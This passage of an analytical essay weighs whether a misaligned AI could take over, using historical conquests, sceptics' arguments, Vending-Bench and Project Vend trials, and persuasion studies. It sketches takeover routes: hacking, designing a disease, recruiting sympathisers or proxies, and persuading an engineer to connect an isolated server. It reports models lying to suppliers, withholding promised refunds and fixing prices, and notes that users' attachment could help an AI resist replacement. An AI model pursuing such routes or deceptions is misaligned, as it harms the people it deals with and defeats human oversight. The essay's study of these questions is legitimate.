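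The main objection to Kokotajlo's conclusion is that epidemics had already wrecked these empires, so their defeat is weak evidence of what a small, clever force can do. The timing supports this objection better in Peru than in Mexico. In the Andes, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage. It killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Disease wasn't a factor in Afonso's campaigns. In the Americas, though, it killed so many people over the following century that the survivors had little chance of driving the Spanish out.

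Luck and selection also explain some of the pattern. Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and starved, and both Cortés and Pizarro came close to the same end. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell to a few hundred men within about 15 years of each other.

These conquests depended on both technology and alliances. Without steel and horses, the Spaniards would have been of little interest as allies, and without allies they would have been a few hundred men far from home. Their moderate technical and social advantages were enough only in combination, and with the help of existing rivalries. This supports the idea that an AI could take over without superhuman persuasion, but not the idea that it could ignore people, unless its technical lead were much larger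 than the conquistadors'.

### What carries over to AI

AI systems already have a version of the advantage that culture gave humans. A language model learns from a large part of what people have written, so it doesn't need a toddler's social skills to inherit human knowledge, and in months it can learn from more text than a person could read in a lifetime. It misses what nobody has written down, including practical skills that people learn by watching and doing, as the Inuit did.

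AI systems may also pass on knowledge better than people do. Training a surgeon takes years, but a developer can copy a trained model as often as the hardware allows. *AGI safety from first principles* lists copying, cultural learning and self-improvement as processes that will matter in the transition from human-level AI to far more capable AI. If humans succeeded because many minds shared what they learned, a large population of AI systems that shared its discoveries could be more dangerous than a single brilliant machine. The systems could have this advantage even if they were bad at persuading people.

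In Pinker's account, humans beat their prey because they could invent new methods faster than the prey could evolve defences. An AI that invented weapons or schemes faster than governments could respond would have a similar advantage over people. But people can respond much faster than prey can evolve defences. In 1853, when American warships arrived to force Japan to open its ports, Japanese officials already knew that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War. Within a few decades, Japan had a modern army and growing industries, and no foreign power had conquered it.

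An AI in its start-up phase also depends on people, whereas early humans never depended on gorillas. That dependence gives people bargaining power, and time to pass laws, inspect AI systems and use other AI tools to watch for trouble. People choose how to train AI systems and how much authority to give them, but gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved.

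## Does greater intelligence bring power over people?

Several sceptics conclude that a superhuman AI could be far cleverer than anyone alive and still gain little power over people. They reason that people, unlike gorillas, can vote, sue and buy clever machines of their own, and would already own the money and the computers when such an AI arrived. Most of these sceptics do expect AI to become very capable.

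### Planning in an unpredictable world

A takeover plan might have to work over years, among millions of people whose reactions the planner must foresee. Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence soon stops helping with such plans. They compare this to weather forecasting, where large computer simulations do much better than rules of thumb over a few days. The advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, and eventually the best simulation is no better than a simple average. If forecast errors doubled every day, to use an invented rate, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

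Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are unpredictable in much the same way, so a strategy too deep for people to follow would gain little over a simple one. Forecasts about AI give this view some support. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss an example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In 2021, Kokotajlo published predictions for the years up to 2026. They were strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he later conceded.

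Barak and Edelman also look at who becomes a leader. Engineers and doctors produce work that others can judge fairly soon, whereas the head of a company chooses a strategy whose value may stay unclear for years. They reason that if leading well depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders should come from the top 0.1% on cognitive tests. They check this against a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who used Swedish army entrance tests to compare men in different occupations.

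| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

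If the scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large company outscores about 80% of men, and the average doctor outscores about 88%. But the company head earns three times as much.

However, these averages mix ability with career choice. Medical schools admit students largely on their grades, so doctors would score well even if high scores did nothing for their patients, while nobody has to pass an exam to run a company. Comparing chief executives with one another is more informative, and their scores rise with the size of the firm. Education or family connections could explain this, but it doesn't suggest that ability is useless to a leader. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would already have hired cleverer ones if it helped. This assumes that boards can tell who will do well, which is difficult if success is as unpredictable as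 Barak and Edelman think.

The averages in the table also all lie within about one and a quarter standard deviations of the mean, so we can't infer from them what a mind far outside the human range could do. Grace doubts that the human range is narrow. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. Computers took about four decades to get from amateur level to beating the world champion in 1997. This is good evidence that people differ a lot in ability, at least in chess. It is weaker evidence about how much better than the best humans a machine could be, and chess programs kept improving until no human could beat them.

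Another reply is that an AI could steer events without predicting them far ahead, if it reacted quickly enough. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a fusion reactor. The hot gas inside is chaotic and would escape in milliseconds if fast, fairly simple control systems didn't constantly correct it. Cortés also improvised when he turned the force that came to arrest him into reinforcements, which he can't have planned before leaving Cuba. An AI that thought much faster than people would be well suited to improvising. But a reactor's control system already has magnets all around the gas, whereas an AI in a data centre would first have to acquire the means to influence society.

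Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error alone. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts at a 100-step task would succeed, but only about 0.004% of attempts at a 1,000-step task, so the AI would rarely get a reward to learn from. A politician also can't rerun an election to try something else, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding partial progress, and they have a commercial reason to try, since businesses are already trying to build more autonomous, goal-directed systems that might be profitable (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

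### Money, allies and rights

Grace's argument would apply even in a perfectly predictable world. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the society around him, and how much of it he has depends on whether he has a job, money, legal rights and people who listen to him. An AI might learn everything Bob's society has written down and still have none of these.

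Even with full access to society, one exceptional mind would add little to what society can already do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to produce better weapons than a whole country can. Such an AI would contribute a lot to some project, and its owners would probably sell that work and keep the money.

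She also argues that intelligence seems to explain little about who has power now. By her rough figures, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected politicians are somewhat smarter than average, but Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force.

Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, and Grace suspects that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. She thinks much of social life could turn out like this, with better advertisements soon meeting more sceptical customers, and brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers. But she accepts that contests are different, because a small advantage can decide who wins even when the winner does nothing new or impressive. A takeover would be a contest, so limited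 room for improvement is less reassuring in that case.

The main reply to Grace is that AI systems may arrive in very large numbers. By the estimate given earlier, a single developer could already run about ten million AI workers, a hundred times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. These workers can't yet do everything well enough to replace scientists, but if they become able to, the intellectual work of such a project would no longer need a nation's worth of people. Grace herself says that AI systems as capable together as a million modern civilisations could probably take over. She also guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and coordinating with one another.

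Grace also mentions an exception for problems that depend on the best mind available, which matters for the engineering route. If no mathematician can solve a problem, humanity can't either, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass all of society by solving it. Finding a flaw in a widely used encryption method might be such a problem. Building a bomb isn't, because it takes a lot of labour as well as insight.

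Large numbers would not give AI systems money, rights or trust. Ten million AI workers with no funds of their own would still depend on whoever pays for their electricity. Grace adds that employers have a reason to avoid AI agents, because nobody can yet verify the agents' goals. Where trust matters, an employer might prefer a person with a simpler tool, even if the agent were slightly better at the job. On the handover route, however, competition gradually weakens this caution, because a firm that insists on trustworthy staff pays more than its rivals.

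Grace's broadest objection is that the usual argument for AI takeover seems to imply that corporations will take over too. Large companies can do things no individual can, and they pursue goals that don't quite match those of the rest of us. They cause real problems, but people don't generally expect them to end human control. One answer is that companies consist of people, many of whom would refuse to help with anything monstrous. Grace replies that proponents of the AI argument should then include this point and explain what is different when the workers aren't human.

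History gives that answer only limited support. The East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up ruling much of India with its own army, most of whose soldiers were Indian. The fact that its employees were human did little to protect the people it conquered. The British state took over its territories in 1858, which shows that a government can bring even a very powerful company under control, though this happened only after a century of company rule and a large rebellion.

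### People with AI tools of their own

Even if an AI has strong strategy, huge numbers and some money, Barak and Edelman argue that it would still have to defeat people who were using AI themselves. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If the engineers and advisers do most of the useful work, the all-AI firm has only a small advantage. An AI takeover would require systems with long-term goals to be far more useful than systems limited to short tasks, and they see little evidence that this will happen.

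The journalist Timothy Lee makes a similar argument in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Understanding AI. He points out that someone playing against a chess program can run another copy and play the moves it recommends, which should win about half the time. Lee therefore thinks the real contest is between the best AI and people advised by the second-best AI. He expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within a few months.

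Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of humans and computers could beat computers playing alone at chess in the 1990s and 2000s. But nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since chess programs improved, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. Still, a person who adds no skill can decide which side the machine plays for, and that would be enough if the machine did as it was told.

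A human partner also slows an AI system down. Grace thinks this matters little for large, one-off tasks such as a scientific project, where consulting a person takes a tiny fraction of the time. It matters more in fast exchanges such as cyberattacks, where an agent can act at once. Defenders may therefore have to let their own AI systems respond without asking anyone, at a time when trusting AI seems most dangerous.

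That trust is the weak point in Lee's chess example, because a second copy of a misaligned AI may be misaligned in the same way. Lee replies that developers can already change how a model behaves with instructions or further training, so people should be able to make copies that help them. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer any of these systems well enough, and that the systems might work together and leave people out. Kraus thinks steering them may be easier than they claim, and that it wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

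Kraus seems right that partial success would be very valuable. A few honest AI systems can be enough to make a conspiracy among them fail. AI systems can also still provide a defence when a few of them are treacherous, if people check the systems' work against one another. But people would need to know that at least some of their systems were honest, and good behaviour alone doesn't prove that.

People may also lack a tool as good as the agent they face. Grace says her own argument could fail this way, because training might produce agents with goals of their own whenever it produces high ability. Even if it doesn't, the second-best AI could be months behind the attacker, which might be able to do a great deal in that time. Lee replies that scientific experiments are slow, a point also made in the nanotechnology debate. He says he might change his mind if a superintelligence could learn to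 design new forms of life within a week, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

### Access and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), blame the word "intelligence" for unclear thinking about advanced AI and propose to talk about capability and power instead. They define capability as how well a system does certain tasks, and power as the ability to change one's surroundings. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, sees the link between capability and power as the central disagreement. People who fear superintelligence expect growing capability to lead more or less automatically to power, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can prevent capability from turning into power.

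In their guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. For example, a medical AI can't treat patients until a hospital buys it, a regulator approves it and doctors learn to use it. Redesigning its own software wouldn't remove these limits, so they don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They also doubt that AI will outperform people at many real-world tasks by as much as it does at chess. They predict that it won't do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

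Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that evolution never selected people for making the most accurate forecasts possible, so there is no reason to think human forecasters are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because people keep improving their tools and training. They think much of an election result can't be predicted from the available information, and that a good team with simple software can already predict almost all of the rest. Both sides could be right. Forecasting may be close to its limit while persuasion isn't, and only experiments can show whether the prediction about persuasion holds.

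Lee notes that during the Second World War, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped make the atomic bomb possible and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their discoveries strengthened Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who controlled the factories, radio stations and armies. Lee adds that a small difference in skill can decide a chess game because the players start with equal pieces, whereas a rogue AI would start with almost nothing against governments and large companies.

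These scientists are weak evidence about misaligned AI because, as far as anyone knows, none of them was trying to seize power. Another physicist on the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, secretly passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. He had no army or political office, but he used the access his employers had given him to help change the balance of power between two countries. Stalin gained from this, but Fuchs went to prison. An AI that could copy itself would be harder to punish, and if it worked inside many laboratories and ministries, it would have far more access than Fuchs did.

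Access is therefore a real obstacle for an AI that escapes onto the internet with no resources, but a much smaller one for an AI that people already use everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly accept this. They write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, which is both a prediction and advice. If governments and companies remove the limits, that will prove the prediction wrong but not the advice. They also decline to predict what would follow the period they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers.

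Critics question how long that period will last. *ai is not normal technology*, an online reply, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. Clark (2026) says in *Import AI 458* that AI can't be treated as normal if it advances as much as he expects. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, so he knows the technology well and has a commercial interest in it. Both objections are reasons not to rely on institutions staying as slow as they have been, though neither shows that hospitals or armies will give AI authority any faster.

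### Shops run by AI

Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive now has some modest real counterparts. In spring 2025, in a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks available online for $15. It also claimed at one point that it would deliver goods in person.

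In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase that used newer models and better tools. The shop no longer lost money in most weeks, largely because the model now had to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Giving the model an AI boss helped much less, since the boss approved most of the requests for special treatment. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, partly by showing it forged documents from a made-up board of directors. That machine ended up with a loss of more than $1,000.

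In these trials, people with ordinary social skills took property from an AI, the reverse of the social route to takeover. This suggests that these models' social judgement was well behind their technical ability.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business. In the first version, published in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied enormously. In one run, it misunderstood a delivery date, decided the business had failed, and tried to report the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

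A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or cheat. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Both models fell far short of that, though stronger models have come out since. Under instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, lied to suppliers and, in a version with several competitors, agreed with them to keep prices high.

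The poor results in real shops give little support to Barak and Edelman, who expected an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one. Their claim was about limits that no amount of ability can remove, whereas the AI shopkeepers mostly failed because they forgot things, made things up or believed what they were told. Later models have improved in all of these areas, and a human manager with the same faults would also have lost money, however predictable the customers were. The tests show that AI systems were not yet good at running a business by themselves, but they are poor evidence of how good those systems could become. The tests were also very small, with no armed rivals and nobody trying to stop the AI from succeeding.

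### What the sceptics concede about engineering

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific research over the next few decades. If they are right about long-term strategy, an AI would find it hard to keep outmanoeuvring governments for years, which is a serious problem for arguments that it could take over through social skill. That difficulty would do much less to stop an AI that breaks into computers or designs a disease. Against those threats, Barak and Edelman rely on people having AI tools that are just as good at engineering, which they suggest could, for example, help prove mathematically that important software is secure.

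The defenders would need to get those tools in time and also put them to use. As a made-up example, suppose that an attacking AI can find and exploit a flaw in hospital software in one day, that a defending AI can find the same flaw and write a repair in one day, and that hospitals take 60 days to install the repair. The two systems are equally good, but the attacker has almost two months to act. The delay might be longer for a new disease, because however quickly an AI designs a vaccine, people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people.

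Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow institutions creates a similar difficulty. They note that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see how much harm the delay does. The obstacles that prevent an AI from quickly gaining authority over air traffic would also prevent defenders from quickly replacing vulnerable equipment, while an attacker doesn't have to follow procurement rules.

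Barak and Edelman could answer that a takeover by engineering also needs long-term planning. They mention that such a plan might involve building laboratories without anyone noticing, and an AI would have to manage this while inspectors, suppliers and neighbours behaved in unexpected ways. This is a strong objection to elaborate engineering schemes but a weaker one to simple schemes. Hacking needs no laboratory, and a plan to stay useful, gather computing power and wait for people to build robots doesn't depend on predicting events in detail.

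A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay also objects that science itself requires long-term vision. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If AI systems learn to carry out research programmes lasting years, they will have acquired some of the long-term planning that Barak and Edelman expect to give them little advantage. Without that ability, they may excel at individual engineering tasks but still be unable to develop a new weapon on their own.

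## How persuasive have AI systems proved?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Nobody has tested exactly that, but AI systems have begun to outperform skilled human persuaders in tests on easier tasks.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders who should be hard to beat, including world championship debaters, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and members of the public who had won a four-round persuasion tournament. In the first three of four experiments, each persuader discussed one of ten British policy questions with a stranger by text, typically for about 14 minutes. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and were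 not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved opinions about 14 points further than the control conversation. The canvassers moved them 6.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held around 10,000 such conversations at work. The debaters moved opinions 6 points less than the AI systems, even though they had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. Among people who initially opposed the view, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

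None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average, so the systems were superhuman at this task in the ordinary sense, at least relative to those people. Politicians, negotiators, experienced salespeople or a friend of the person being persuaded might have done better.

Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but didn't close it, whereas slowing the AI down did.

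| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very closely. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from delivering more information. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the slowed AI, because it was still instructed to persuade with facts, and a different approach might work better in 50 words. Even so, this advantage is unlike the uncanny insight into people that some takeover stories assume. An AI adviser that writes long memos would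 keep the advantage, but one that speaks with people would probably benefit less from it.

Current models may be worse than people at finding out what someone wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models tried to persuade a simple program with its own values. People did better when the persuader had to ask the program about those values. An AI would need this skill to win over a particular official.

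The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to give that charity part of a £1 bonus from the study. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6p more, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI raised 14.7p more per person than the canvassers, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI, so much of the difference came from larger gifts.

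The AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but that ratio is less certain than the difference in pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. Canvassers also usually work face to face, and a text chat takes away their voice and presence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. When people in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, the researchers detected no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

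The first version of the study appeared in June 2026 under the title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted its description of the human experts as the "most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". The revised version says only that AI out-persuaded the experts tested in text conversation, which describes the result more fairly.

### What makes an AI persuasive?

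Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in an earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

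Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a model trained with a million times as much would gain less than 10 points. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but it shows no sign of a threshold beyond which people become unable to resist persuasion.

Further training after the main run made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict the most persuasive of a dozen or more draft replies, which the first model then sent. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, as good as one of the GPT-4o versions. A group with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive system.

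Giving the AI personal information about the listener added 0.43 points on average, much less than people often fear. An earlier study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated with GPT-4 or with each other, seems to contradict this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that, with personal information, GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% and raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% over a human without it. These two figures express the same result, since going from an even chance to 64.4% raises the odds by about 81%. I would give more weight to the later study, which found the 0.43-point gain, because it was far larger and tested several ways of personalising.

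Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested, moving opinions 27% further than just telling them to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

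The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it said more false things but didn't become more persuasive. Listeners may still not have noticed the falsehoods. In the later study with debaters, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. They had a few minutes and little reason to check. A minister with a staff of researchers could check much more easily, though the staff may be using the same AI.

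### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Before these studies, the best-known evidence that AI could change firmly held beliefs came from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with believers about the evidence they found convincing, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true.

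*Science* has since published a warning about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The finding still looks sound, however. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 show a fall of about 20%, and Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

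It was also reassuring, because the AI had persuaded people with the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether falsehood would work as well. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version promoted the theories almost as effectively.

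Very large changes in belief were more common towards the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of those who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it increased belief in the theories less, by about 4.6 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the theories.

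After the experiment, an AI rebutted the false claims in another conversation, and belief fell below its starting level. An AI that wins someone over with lies would therefore have to keep them away from other advisers, or control what those advisers say. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* can do this, but an ordinary chatbot can't.

### How hard are people to persuade?

Political campaigns spend billions of dollars on persuasion, with surprisingly little effect. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits, calls, letters and advertisements. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds by contacting people long before election day, but the effect usually faded before they voted. There were exceptions, for instance when a candidate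 held unusually unpopular views and the campaign worked to find voters who might care.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that this is what we should expect. If listening to others usually harmed the listener, people would have evolved to stop listening. He thinks people compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and what the speaker stands to gain. They make mistakes, but mostly by rejecting things they should accept. Many of the false beliefs that do spread have little effect on behaviour. In 2016, many Americans said they believed that a restaurant in Washington was the centre of a child abuse ring. One of them went there with a rifle to free the children, but most did nothing, which is not what we would expect from people who really thought children were in danger.

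The AI experiments are consistent with Mercier's theory. When people have no stake in a policy question and their partner is well informed and seems to have no ulterior motive, they have fairly good reasons to change a survey answer. The theory implies that people become more careful as the stakes rise, which the experiments haven't tested.

The experiments also paid people to read the arguments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that a campaign has to get voters' attention before it can change their minds. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot arguing about immigration did about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher, both immediately and five weeks later. In a second experiment on three issues, chatbots did no better than real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of reaching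 people, the researchers estimate that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary methods, but that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily.

These chatbots probably did worse than the ones that beat the debaters partly because of their instructions. Chen and colleagues used older versions of Claude and told them to build rapport, listen and show compassion. In the first experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 258 words in the whole conversation, fewer than the later systems wrote in an average message. The 2025 study of 707 issues found that a prompt based on this style of canvassing did worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive. The results are therefore compatible. Parity with advertisements in early 2025 is no longer a good guide to how persuasive the best systems can be once somebody is reading.

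### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion helps a takeover only if that person acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a non-political chat.

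The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, although with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, we can't assume that an AI that is good at changing people's opinions will be equally good at getting them to act.

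The people most likely to act were those who already agreed. This suggests that an AI seeking human help would do better to search for sympathisers than to convert opponents. For example, it could back several ambitious politicians as proxies. Searching for sympathisers is less helpful if the AI needs the cooperation of a particular general or security engineer who disagrees.

A petition takes a minute to sign and a donation of 21p costs almost nothing, but a data-centre engineer who connected an isolated server for an AI would risk her job and possibly prosecution. She would have to hide what she had done, perhaps for months, while colleagues gave her reasons to think again. Unlike the study participants, she also wouldn't have volunteered to take part. A shift of 14 points in the average stranger's opinion is therefore very weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade her.

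Human fraud gives a better idea of what is possible. Romance scammers persuade some victims to send their life savings over many months and hide it from their families. The scammers seldom need exceptional talent, because they approach thousands of people and continue with the few who respond. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which they used AI to fake his colleagues' faces and voices. He had the authority to move the money and thought he was following orders, so the criminals didn't need to change his opinion about anything. The most dangerous social skill may therefore be impersonation, which these persuasion experiments don't measure.

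The experiments could also understate how persuasive an AI can be. They mostly measured the effect of a single short conversation, whereas an assistant may talk to the same person every day for years. The effects of many conversations might add up, or people might get used to the AI and stop listening.

### Attachment and delusions

The available evidence on prolonged contact with chatbots comes mainly from people who become attached to them or develop delusions while using them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With around 800 million weekly users, those percentages represent roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI used its own definitions and automated methods, and such rare conversations are hard to count.

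These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the problems. Roughly 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder in any year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users would have many psychotic users even if it affected nobody. Reports of individual cases come mostly from families, doctors and journalists, and have no comparison group. Somebody who is becoming ill may spend all night talking to a chatbot because of the illness. A chatbot that agrees with everything plausibly makes some delusions worse, but nobody has measured how often.

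In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The trial doesn't show that heavy use caused this, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use. Lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

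In some individual cases, people did take serious personal risks. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in a failed attempt to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika chatbot, which encouraged him. He was psychotic at the time, and seems to have formed the idea before he started using the chatbot. His case is evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a terrible plan, but weak evidence that it can persuade a healthy person to adopt one.

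Users' attachment to an AI has influenced a powerful organisation at least once. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o did nothing to organise the protests. Having millions of fond users would help an AI that wanted to avoid replacement, but their affection delayed GPT-4o's removal by only about six months. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

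### Which claims hold up, and how to test the rest

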